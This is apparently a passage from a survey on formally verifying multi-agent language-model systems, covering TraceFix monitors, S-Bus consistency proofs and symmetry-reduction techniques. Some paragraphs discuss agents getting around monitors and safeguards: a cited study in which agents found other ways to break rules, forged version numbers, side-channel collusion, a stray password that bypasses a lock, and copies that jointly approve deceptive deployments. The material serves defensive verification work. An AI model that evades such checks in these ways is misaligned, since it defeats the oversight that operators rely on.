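When a fleet runs under TraceFix, each agent's prompt contains its verified program. A monitor rejects any message or lock request that the topology doesn't allow, and the software makes an agent wait if another agent holds the lock it wants. Xia and colleagues compared this arrangement with three others, running each arrangement 432 times with the smaller model gpt-5-mini as the agents. In some runs they deliberately made tools fail. In livelock, agents keep acting without making progress.

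| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified programs in prompts, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompts based on the protocol, without topology checks | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Agents coordinate in a chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a separate experiment on the value of verification, the researchers ran each of 15 tasks with the monitor under two protocols, one that had passed TLC and one that had failed. Across 270 runs in total, 31.1% of those with failed protocols ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 14.1% of those with verified protocols. Average completion of the tasks' objectives was 72.6% with failed protocols and 82.1% with verified ones.

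This is a clear improvement, but some deadlocks remain under the monitor, even though TLC had proved that the verified protocols never deadlock. Xia and colleagues attribute them to agents taking steps in the wrong order. TLC checks programs whose steps have a fixed order, while the monitor checks only whether the topology allows each step, so it accepts both requests when an agent takes its second lock before its first. The verified model is therefore not an over-approximation of the running fleet.

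Mutual exclusion doesn't depend on the order of steps, because the software enforces it directly. When gpt-5-mini agents coordinated in a chat room, there were 879 lock violations, but no run with the monitor had any. The property that relied on agents following their prompts, however, sometimes failed.

An accurate model of the monitored fleet would let each agent attempt any operation in its topology at any time. This model would pass the check for mutual exclusion, but it would fail the check for deadlock whenever two agents could each take one lock and then request the other's. Repairs in TraceFix change the agents' programs but not the topology, so they don't remove these deadlocks from the model.

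Xia and colleagues suggest giving the monitor a simple program counter for each agent, so it can reject steps that come too early or too late. Alternatively, the lock service could enforce the order in which agents take locks, which would rule out circular waiting whatever the agents chose. Either change would make the proof apply to more of what the fleet does.

However, stricter enforcement can make it harder to handle unexpected failures. The mediator had the lowest rate of deadlock and livelock, but it met every objective in fewer than half of its runs because it couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. A strictly enforced protocol has to include the agents' ways of recovering from failures, and each of these adds states to the search.

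The checker's limits can also affect the protocol. When TLC ran out of time on some of the hardest tasks, the repairs simplified the agents' choices and retries. The proof is valid for the simplified protocol, but that protocol may no longer do everything the task requires. Xia and colleagues call this semantic drift, and verification helped less consistently on the tasks where it was a problem.

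### S-Bus and proofs for any number of agents

Khan (2026) checks S-Bus, a server through which agents read and change shared documents. Suppose one agent reads a database schema and starts writing code for it, but another agent changes the schema before the code is ready. The first agent's code is now wrong, although neither agent has overwritten the other's work. S-Bus records the version of every document that each agent fetches. When an agent tries to commit a change, the server rejects it if another document the agent fetched has changed since. The agent then has to read the new version and try again.

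In tests of this check, agents planned data pipelines, and each agent owned one document and read the others. None of the 638 commits in 40 trials with the check on relied on an outdated version of another document, compared with 590 of 639 in 40 trials with it off.

Khan's formal model lets agents read, commit and time out in any order, and leaves out what they write. With three agents and three documents, TLC explored 20,763,484 states without finding a violation. A search with four agents and tighter limits covered 2,811,301 states, but the full four-agent search has not been done.

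Khan also used TLAPS, a proof system for TLA+, to prove two central claims for any number of agents. One is that no agent's record contains a version newer than the current one. The other is that a commit succeeds only if the other documents in the agent's record are unchanged. The proof consists of 687 machine-checked parts and relies on one unproved axiom about functions. No algorithm can check every fleet size for every protocol, because that problem is undecidable, but a person can still find a proof for a particular protocol.

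The proof doesn't hold for every choice an agent could make, because Khan assumes that agents never forge their requests. A malicious agent could send a false version number or a false list of what it had read. Khan plans to have agents sign their requests. Signatures would stop one agent from posing as another, but wouldn't by themselves stop an agent from lying about what it had read.

### Models that look for failures

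Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* instead uses TLC to show that certain failures can happen. In one example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds preparing a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books the old date. Khan defines four failures of this general kind, and TLC produced a run showing each one with only two agents, two pieces of shared memory and four operations.

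Most of the work went into proving that programs can detect or prevent these failures. In these proofs, Khan assumes that an agent's output depends only on what it reads and which tools it sees, so the same input always gives the same output. This is true if the software records and replays an agent's replies, but false for ordinary sampling. Khan concedes that an agent with up-to-date information might have written the same thing anyway. S-Bus avoids the problem by comparing version numbers, which don't depend on how an agent would have reacted.

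AgentVerify treats the language model as an oracle that may return any permitted answer, but it mainly analyses recorded runs of a single agent. This can reveal violations in those runs but cannot rule them out in others. Dantas and colleagues judge AgentVerify's evaluation to be at high risk of bias.

Even a small model can be wrong. *Token Coherence* reports that TLC found two agents writing at once after a rule that invalidates other agents' copies was removed. But in the specification as printed, writing also invalidates every other copy, so the second agent in the reported run couldn't have written. The printed version prevents two simultaneous writers with or without the rule, so a successful check of that property is no evidence that the rule is needed.

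### How much could symmetry have saved?

Xia and colleagues report no symmetry reduction, and Khan reports none for the three-agent and four-agent searches. The table estimates the most that symmetry reduction could have saved, assuming that agents with the same role have matching programs. The last column is the number of states divided by the number of permutations, so the real quotient would have at least this many states.

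| Model | States searched | Interchangeable agents | Permutations | Fewest states left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceFix, survey paper | 7.7 million | 4 researchers | 24 | 321,000 |
| TraceFix, code integration | 6.1 million | 3 developers | 6 | 1.0 million |
| TraceFix, drug discovery | 56,000 | None among 7 specialists | 1 | 56,000 |
| S-Bus, 3 agents | 20.8 million | 3 agents | 6 | 3.5 million |
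| S-Bus, 4 agents, tighter limits | 2.8 million | 4 agents | 24 | 117,000 |

Any symmetry in the survey task would have to swap the researchers together with their channels and the locks on their sections. To use TLC's symmetry reduction, an engineer would also have to replace the researchers' four separate programs with one template, because a language model that writes four programs separately may introduce small differences that break the symmetry. The full search took only 45 seconds, so the effort would hardly be worthwhile for this team, but it might be for a team with ten researchers.

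In another TraceFix task, seven agents share a codebase with seven locks, and the reduction in states depends on which agents use which locks. If every agent may edit every file, the agents are interchangeable even when they take the locks in alphabetical order, and the 2.1 million states could shrink to as few as about 420. If each agent uses a different pair of locks, taking them in alphabetical order may leave no symmetry, as with the dining philosophers.

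S-Bus would benefit more. If the model also treats the documents alike, the three agents and three documents have 3! × 3! = 36 permutations, which could reduce the three-agent search to about 577,000 states. Symmetry reduction might also make the full four-agent search practical.

Khan did use symmetry reduction on a separate model of S-Bus running on several servers. This appears to be the only published check that merges the states of a language-model fleet by permuting its agents. The model has two agents and three servers, which gives 2! × 3! = 12 permutations. TLC stored 247,249 states, so a search without symmetry reduction would have covered at most about 3 million. Khan also checked a temporal property of this model. If that check also used the symmetry declaration, TLC's warning about symmetry and liveness applies to it.

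Some related work keeps agents distinct for good reason. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, treat two records of a team's work as equivalent if they differ only in unimportant details, such as newly generated identifiers. But both records must still assign each task to the same agent, because the audit is meant to establish who was responsible for what.

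### Errors of meaning and side channels

These models leave out much of what goes wrong with language models. An agent can follow a protocol perfectly and still write nonsense. Agents can also influence each other in ways the models don't include, for example through comments in a shared file.

S-Bus provides evidence for the first part of the objection. In 180 trials, several agents wrote to the same document. The final text contradicted itself in every trial with the consistency check turned on, compared with 85.6% of trials with it off. The check prevented agents from silently overwriting each other, but this also preserved all their contradictory contributions. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus only where each agent writes its own document.

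A free-choice proof still holds if two workers secretly agree on a plan through a side channel. The plan changes which actions they choose, but the checker has already followed every combination of permitted actions. The rule against simultaneous deployments holds even if all 20 workers conspire to break it, as long as the server accepts deployments only from the worker with the lock. An action that the model omits is much more serious than a side channel. If a worker finds an old password that lets it deploy without the lock, the proof no longer covers the fleet.

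Hidden communication does matter when the property concerns information. S-Bus can check only the documents an agent fetched through the server. On one set of tasks, just 26.1% of the documents agents referred to were fetched in the same step, and the rest came from their conversation history. Counting earlier fetches raises the figure to 99.8% of the documents agents reported using. But agents often named documents they hadn't used, and Khan estimates true coverage is below 70%.

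Defenders of these models can reply that the guarantee covers only the coordination layer, meaning the locks, messages and commits that ordinary software controls. This guarantee is still useful, because testing is bad at finding faults in that layer. Other methods, such as code review and tests of the finished product, have to check the content of the agents' work.

Even within this layer, blocking individual actions may not be enough. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions with tools. The safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other ways to break the rules. In most settings, fewer than one task in 20 ended with a correct result and no violation. Nobody has yet replicated the study, but it suggests that an engineer should start from everything an agent's tools and credentials let it do, not just the actions the designers had in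 mind.

A checker also can't determine whether the rule itself is right. Sterling's proof explicitly excludes badly written rules, which the gatekeeper would enforce just as it would good ones. Language models can't yet write rules dependably. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

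## What can be proved when agents are only roughly alike?

An engineer can always make different agents interchangeable by adding steps to the model, but the added steps may cause false alarms. Some differences are harmless enough that a checker can merge states as if the agents were identical and still give exact answers. With others, the checker must track which agents differ, though often only in part of the search.

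Two fleets each have 20 workers and a correct lock. In the first, worker 1 has priority, so it gets the lock whenever the lock is free and it is waiting. In the second, worker 7 has an extra tool. While waiting, it may start reading the server's logs, and it goes back to waiting when it finishes. Ordinary symmetry reduction can swap only the other 19 workers in each fleet, and it stores 98 states for the first fleet and 137 for the second.

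### Near and rough symmetry

In *From Asymmetry to Full Symmetry*, Emerson and Trefler (1999) start with one reader and one writer that share data. Each is neutral, trying or critical, and if both are trying, the writer goes first. The system has eight reachable states. Swapping the two processes turns every step into another step the system allows, except the one where the writer becomes critical while both are trying, because the reader may not do the same.

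This exception is harmless because the state with both processes trying is the only state in its orbit. The quotient's arrow from this state to "one critical, one trying" matches a step in the real system. Merging reduces the system to five states without losing anything.

Emerson and Trefler call a permutation π of the states a near automorphism if, for every step s → t, either π(s) → π(t) is also a step or no permutation changes s. The second condition rarely helps in larger fleets. Suppose workers 1 and 2 of the priority fleet are waiting, the rest are idle, and worker 1 takes the lock. Swapping workers 1 and 2 gives a step that the rules forbid, in which worker 2 takes the lock while worker 1 waits. The second condition fails too, because swapping workers 2 and 3 changes the starting state, so the swap of workers 1 and 2 is not a near automorphism.

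Rough symmetry covers this case by ranking the agents. Suppose agent i takes a step in state s, and s′ is any state in the same orbit. Let j be the highest-ranked agent in s′ with the local state that i had in s. The definition requires that some permutation turn s into s′, i into j, and i's step into a step that j can take. Emerson and Trefler prove that the quotient of a roughly symmetric system matches the system step by step. The priority fleet is roughly symmetric if worker 1 ranks first, because the highest-ranked waiting worker can always take a free lock.

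### Virtual symmetry

*Virtual Symmetry Reduction* (Emerson, Havlicek and Trefler, 2000) gives a more general condition. Let R be the set of the system's steps, and let R′ again be the enlarged set that also includes their renamed versions. The system is virtually symmetric if, for every step s → t in R′, R contains a step s → g(t) for some permutation g in the group. R may lack the step s → t itself if it has a step from s to another state in the orbit of t.

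Virtual symmetry is the weakest condition that makes each state match its own orbit. If one state in orbit A can step into orbit B but another state in A can't, the quotient allows a move that the second state can't match. Virtual symmetry rules out exactly this case. It also makes it safe to compute successors from a single representative, which was unsafe in the earlier example where a false declaration of symmetry hid a bug.

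In the priority fleet, the step that gives the lock to worker 1 leads to the same numbers of idle, waiting and deploying workers as a step that gives it to any other worker. The checker can therefore merge states under all permutations of the 20 workers and store 41 states instead of 98. The saving is much greater if the lock always goes to the waiting worker with the lowest number. Ordinary symmetry reduction merges none of that fleet's 11,534,336 states, but virtual symmetry again reduces them to 41.

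The property must still be permutation-invariant, so the 41 states can't show that worker 20 may wait forever under a fixed order of priority.

Virtual symmetry also covers priorities that change during a run. Emerson and colleagues give the example of a one-lane bridge, where cars in the direction that has access go first. Two teams of ten workers could share a server similarly if a worker may start waiting only when nobody from the other team is waiting or deploying. No fixed ranking describes this rule, but virtual symmetry applies because whenever the enlarged model lets a worker from the wrong team start waiting, the team with access has an idle member who can do so instead. The engineer also has to define steps for states in which both teams are active, although the fleet never reaches them. In the bridge example, any idle process may start trying in such a state.

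### Why an extra tool is harder

Emerson and colleagues give a test that counts the steps present in R′ but missing from R. Suppose all the missing steps make the same change of local state, such as from waiting to deploying. The system is then virtually symmetric under all permutations if and only if every state with missing steps has fewer missing steps than agents in the local state being left.

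In the priority fleet, if worker 1 and four others are waiting, only the other four workers' steps are missing. That is fewer than five, so the fleet passes. In the fleet with the extra tool, suppose five workers are waiting and worker 7 is idle. The enlarged model lets any of the five read the logs, but the real fleet lets none of them. All five steps are missing, so the fleet fails.

A fleet whose agents have different tools can pass the test if enough agents have each tool. Suppose 20 workers share two tools, at least ten workers can use each tool, and at most five at a time may be occupied with each, meaning waiting for it or using it. If four workers are occupied with the first tool, at most five are occupied with the second, so at least one of the ten who can use the first tool is idle. That worker can take the step that the enlarged model allows any worker to take. Emerson and colleagues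 prove the general version, which requires the limit for each tool to be at most the smallest number of workers able to use any one tool, divided by the number of tools.

### The cost of checking virtual symmetry

Counting the missing steps in every state means going through the unreduced state space, which symmetry reduction is meant to avoid. Wei, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2005) found a test that needs less computation for systems in which agents take turns and the group contains all permutations (*Identification and Counter Abstraction for Full Virtual Symmetry*).

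Their test checks, for each kind of local move, whether at least one agent can make it in a given state. The system is virtually symmetric if and only if, for every move, the answer depends only on how many agents are in each local state. In the priority fleet, some worker can start deploying whenever the lock is free and at least one worker is waiting, which depends only on the counts. In the other fleet, a worker can start reading logs only if worker 7 is waiting, and the counts don't show which workers are waiting.

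A program can turn this test into a formula about whole numbers and pass it to a solver, without building the state space. The problem is NP-complete, but Wei and colleagues solved it quickly when the agents fell into a few groups. For 100 processes with ten local states each and five priority levels, the test took 0.07 seconds, and the whole check took 0.34 seconds instead of 241 seconds. With 100 priority levels, one solver needed many hours for the test and another took 17 seconds.

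### Adaptive symmetry reduction

When a system fails the test, the checker can start by treating all agents alike and separate them only after a step that depends on how they differ. *Adaptive Symmetry Reduction* (Wahl, 2007) illustrates this with two readers, numbered 1 and 2, and a writer, numbered 3. Any of them may enter its critical section when no other process is in one, and a reader may also enter when only the other reader is.

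The checker attaches a record to each state it stores. The record divides the agents into groups, and the stored state represents every arrangement that permutes agents within a group. At the start, all three are in one group. One path through the search looks like this:

| Stored state | Groups | Real states represented |
|---|---|---|
| NNN | 1, 2, 3 together | 1 |
| NNT | 1, 2, 3 together | 3 |
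| NTT | 1, 2, 3 together | 3 |
| NTC | 1, 2, 3 together | 6 |
| CC, N | 1 and 2 together, 3 apart | 1 |
| CC, T | 1 and 2 together, 3 apart | 1 |

The first four states involve only steps that any agent could take. In NTC, one agent is already critical, so another can become critical only under the special rule for readers. That rule applies in two of the six real states that NTC represents, those with one reader critical, the other trying and the writer neutral. Both lead to the state with two critical readers and a neutral writer. From then on, the checker records the writer's state separately from the readers', so it doesn't wrongly report that a reader and the writer can be critical together.

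Along a path, groups can split but never rejoin, but the checker discards a new state if a stored state represents every arrangement the new one does. If one of the two critical readers becomes neutral, the new state has one critical reader, one neutral reader and a neutral writer. The checker has already stored NNC with all three agents in one group. That state represents this arrangement too, so the checker drops the new state and its record. The complete search stores nine states: the six in the table, TTT, NNC and TTC. They represent all 22 reachable states.

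Virtual symmetry doesn't hold here. When reader 2 is in its critical section and the other two agents are trying to enter theirs, reader 1 may enter. Swapping agents 2 and 3 gives a state in which the writer is in its critical section and neither reader may enter.

Wahl proves that the method finds exactly the reachable states, however the agents differ. The property being checked may even name a particular agent. But the way the method discards states breaks the step-by-step match with the full system, so it can check only safety properties.

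In the fleet with the extra tool, worker 7 stays grouped with the others until it reads the logs. The search needs 80 states: 41 in which all 20 workers are in one group, and 39 in which worker 7 is reading logs and the other 19 are grouped together. If the checker keeps worker 7 separate throughout, the search needs 137 states.

### Guarded quotients

*Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry In Model Checking* describes another solution, which also works for liveness. The method adds the missing steps to make the system symmetric, builds the annotated quotient of the enlarged system, and labels each arrow with a guard, a condition that identifies which steps belong to the original system.

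In the priority fleet, when worker 1 is waiting, the guard on taking the lock allows only worker 1 to take it. The checker unwinds the annotated quotient by keeping track of worker 1 and following only the arrows whose guards hold. The unwound structure matches the original system step by step. After a further reduction that merges equivalent states, the structure never has more states than the ordinary quotient.

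Without its guards, the quotient is an over-approximation, so for a permutation-invariant safety property the checker needs the guards only to find out whether an apparent violation is a false alarm. The table compares the methods on our two fleets:

| Method | Priority for worker 1 | Extra tool for worker 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No symmetry reduction | 11,534,336 | 17,039,360 |
| Swapping the other 19 workers | 98 | 137 |
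| Virtual symmetry | 41 | Doesn't apply |
| Adaptive reduction | 79 | 80 |
| Guarded quotient before unwinding | 41 | 441 |
| Guarded quotient after unwinding | 98 | 137 |

The guarded quotient needs 441 states for the extra tool because the enlarged system lets several workers read logs at once, which the real fleet never does. Adding steps to restore symmetry can therefore make the search larger.

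These methods reduce the search more when the agents fall into many small classes. Wahl tested a controller that allocates a resource to 18 clients in nine priority classes of two. A search without symmetry reduction reached 1,310,716 states. Ordinary symmetry reduction cut this to 78,729, and the adaptive method cut it to 505. With 80 clients, one of which had priority, the adaptive method took one second and stored 558 states.

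*Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry In Model Checking* reports smaller gains on a similar controller with 80 clients. When four clients each had their own level of priority above the rest, the guarded method took 51 seconds rather than 97 and used less than a third of the memory that ordinary symmetry reduction did. With only one prioritised client, the guarded method was slightly slower, taking 14 seconds rather than 12.

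Chu and Jaffar, in *A Complete Method for Symmetry Reduction in Safety Verification*, object that such methods compress the stored states without making the search exponentially faster, because the checker has to unpack merged states to find their successors. This unpacking slows the checker when a rule distinguishes many agents from one another. It mattered little in Wahl's tests with 18 or fewer clients, where the adaptive search took almost no time and the slowest full search took more than seven minutes.

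Chu and Jaffar instead reuse the reason why part of a search was safe. In one of their examples, processes 1 and 2 each add their own number to a shared total, which must not exceed 3. After process 1 acts, the total is 1. The checker explores what follows and finds that this is safe as long as the total is at most 1, because process 2 will add 2. Swapping the processes shows that if process 2 acts first, what follows is safe as long as the total is at most 2, because process 1 will add 1. The total in that case is 2, so the checker skips it. Ordinary symmetry reduction couldn't skip it, because the two totals differ. The same reasoning could apply to agents that draw different amounts from a shared budget.

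### Merging states with probabilities

Matching the possible steps isn't enough if the property involves probabilities. In a Markov chain, let P(s, t) be the probability of moving from state s to state t in one step. Merging is exact if, for any orbits A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B:

Σ P(s, t) = Σ P(s′, t) for all s and s′ in A, where both sums run over the states t in B.

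A chain with this property is lumpable. The merged chain uses these totals as its probabilities, so it gives every sequence of orbits the same probability as the original chain does. The chance of reaching a bad orbit within T steps is therefore the same in both chains.

Automorphisms that preserve probabilities guarantee lumpability. If π maps s to s′, it also maps B onto itself, so each term in the first sum has an equal term in the second. PRISM's symmetry reductions rely on this.

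Lumpability allows some asymmetry, as virtual symmetry does. It doesn't matter which waiting worker takes the lock if the chance that *someone* takes it depends only on the counts. But suppose a lone waiting worker takes a free lock with probability 1/2 at each step if it is worker 1, and 1/4 otherwise. The possible steps still match, so the fleet is virtually symmetric, but the chain isn't lumpable because two states in the same orbit have different chances of moving to "one worker deploying".

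The engineer can still merge these states and calculate bounds on the chance of a violation. In the merged model, the probability may be either 1/2 or 1/4 at each visit. This makes the model a Markov decision process, and a probabilistic checker can find its highest and lowest chances of a violation, with the real chance lying between them.

### Copies that fail together

Symmetry doesn't make agents independent. Suppose three copies of a model review each deployment, which goes ahead only if all three approve it. Each copy wrongly approves about 1% of bad deployments. If their errors were independent, the three would all wrongly approve about one bad deployment in a million.

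But copies with the same weights may find the same cases difficult. Suppose 1% of bad deployments are deceptive and each copy approves those with probability 90%, while it approves the others with probability 0.1%. A single copy's error rate is still about 1%, since 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00999. The chance that all three fail is now

0.01 × 0.9³ + 0.99 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0073,

which is about 7,300 times higher than under independence. In both cases we can swap the copies without changing any probability, so no test of interchangeability can distinguish the two.

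The engineer can model the correlation with a shared variable that records whether the deployment is deceptive. The variable does not refer to any particular agent, so every permutation of the copies remains an automorphism. The copies' errors are independent given the variable's value. Estimating how often the copies fail together requires tests that give several of them the same case, because separate tests measure only each copy's 1% failure rate.

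### How small differences add up

Small differences in the agents' preferences don't affect a free-choice proof, but they matter when the engineer models every agent with one template to calculate the chance of a violation.

Suppose each agent's choice is always within ε of the template's in total variation. This means that the probabilities of any set of actions differ by at most ε. Over T steps, with n agents acting at every step, the chance of a violation differs from the template fleet's by at most nTε. The proof runs the two fleets side by side:

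1. Start both fleets in the same state. As long as their histories agree, each agent and its template face the same situation.
2. Two distributions within ε of each other overlap by at least 1 − ε. We can therefore draw the two choices together so that each has the right distribution and they differ with probability at most ε.
3. The fleets make nT pairs of choices. The chance that any pair differs is at most the sum of the separate chances, nTε.
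4. If no pair differs, the two runs are identical, so either both contain a violation or neither does.

With 20 agents, 100 steps and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 20 × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.2. To bring it down to 0.001, ε must be at most 0.0000005. Even for a single action that the template never takes, showing with 95% confidence that an agent's probability of taking it is no higher than this requires about six million runs in each situation, none of which contain the action. If only one agent acts at each step, as in our dispatcher example, the bound is Tε, which is 0.01 for the original ε. A bound of 0.001 then requires ε to be at most 0.00001.

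The proof doesn't assume that the agents are independent, but ε has to hold given everything that has happened so far, including the choices other agents have already made in the same step. Suppose the template fleet's reviewers each err 1% of the time, independently, while the real ones also err 1% of the time but always together. Considered alone, each real reviewer matches the template exactly. But once one has erred, the next errs with probability 1 instead of 0.01, so ε is 0.99.

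### Tighter bounds

Without more information about the fleet, the bound can't be much lower. If each agent takes a fatal action with probability 0.0001 at each step and the template never does, the chance of a violation is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18. More information can give a much smaller bound.

Some differences disappear when the checker merges states. Suppose a dispatcher should choose evenly among 20 idle workers but chooses worker 1 with probability 70%. Its choice differs from the template's by 0.65 in total variation, which makes the previous bound useless. But if the workers are otherwise interchangeable, every choice leads to the same orbit, so the bias has no effect on a permutation-invariant safety property.

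We can therefore compare probabilities of moving between orbits. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the next-orbit probabilities of a real state and those of its orbit in the merged model. The side-by-side argument then gives an error of at most Tδ. This form of approximate lumping helps most when agents differ mainly in which teammate they prefer.

A bound can also account for how much one unusual choice matters. Let Δ be the largest difference that a single choice can make to the chance of a later violation, assuming all later choices follow the template. The proof replaces the template's choices with the real agents' choices one at a time, starting with the first. Each replacement moves at most ε of the probability from some actions to others, so it changes the chance of a violation by at most εΔ. The nT replacements together change it by at most nTεΔ.

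If no single choice can change the chance of a violation by more than 0.01, the bound of 0.2 falls to 0.002. Keeping the error within 0.001 then allows an ε of 0.00005, 100 times larger than before. The engineer can calculate Δ from the template fleet alone, so the checker can use the merged state space.

Even an error of 0.002 is too large if the template fleet's chance of a violation is one in a million. A relative bound is better for such rare events. If no real agent ever takes an action with more than 1 + r times the template's probability, a run of nT choices is at most (1 + r)ⁿᵀ times as likely as in the template fleet. The same factor bounds the increase in the probability of a violation. With 2,000 choices and r = 0.0001, the factor is about 1.22, so a chance of one in a million rises to at most 1.22 in a million.

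This condition is much stricter than a small total variation distance, because it requires that the real agent never take an action that has zero probability in the template. It is also impractical to confirm by sampling, since estimating a probability of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01% of that probability would take about 100 billion runs.
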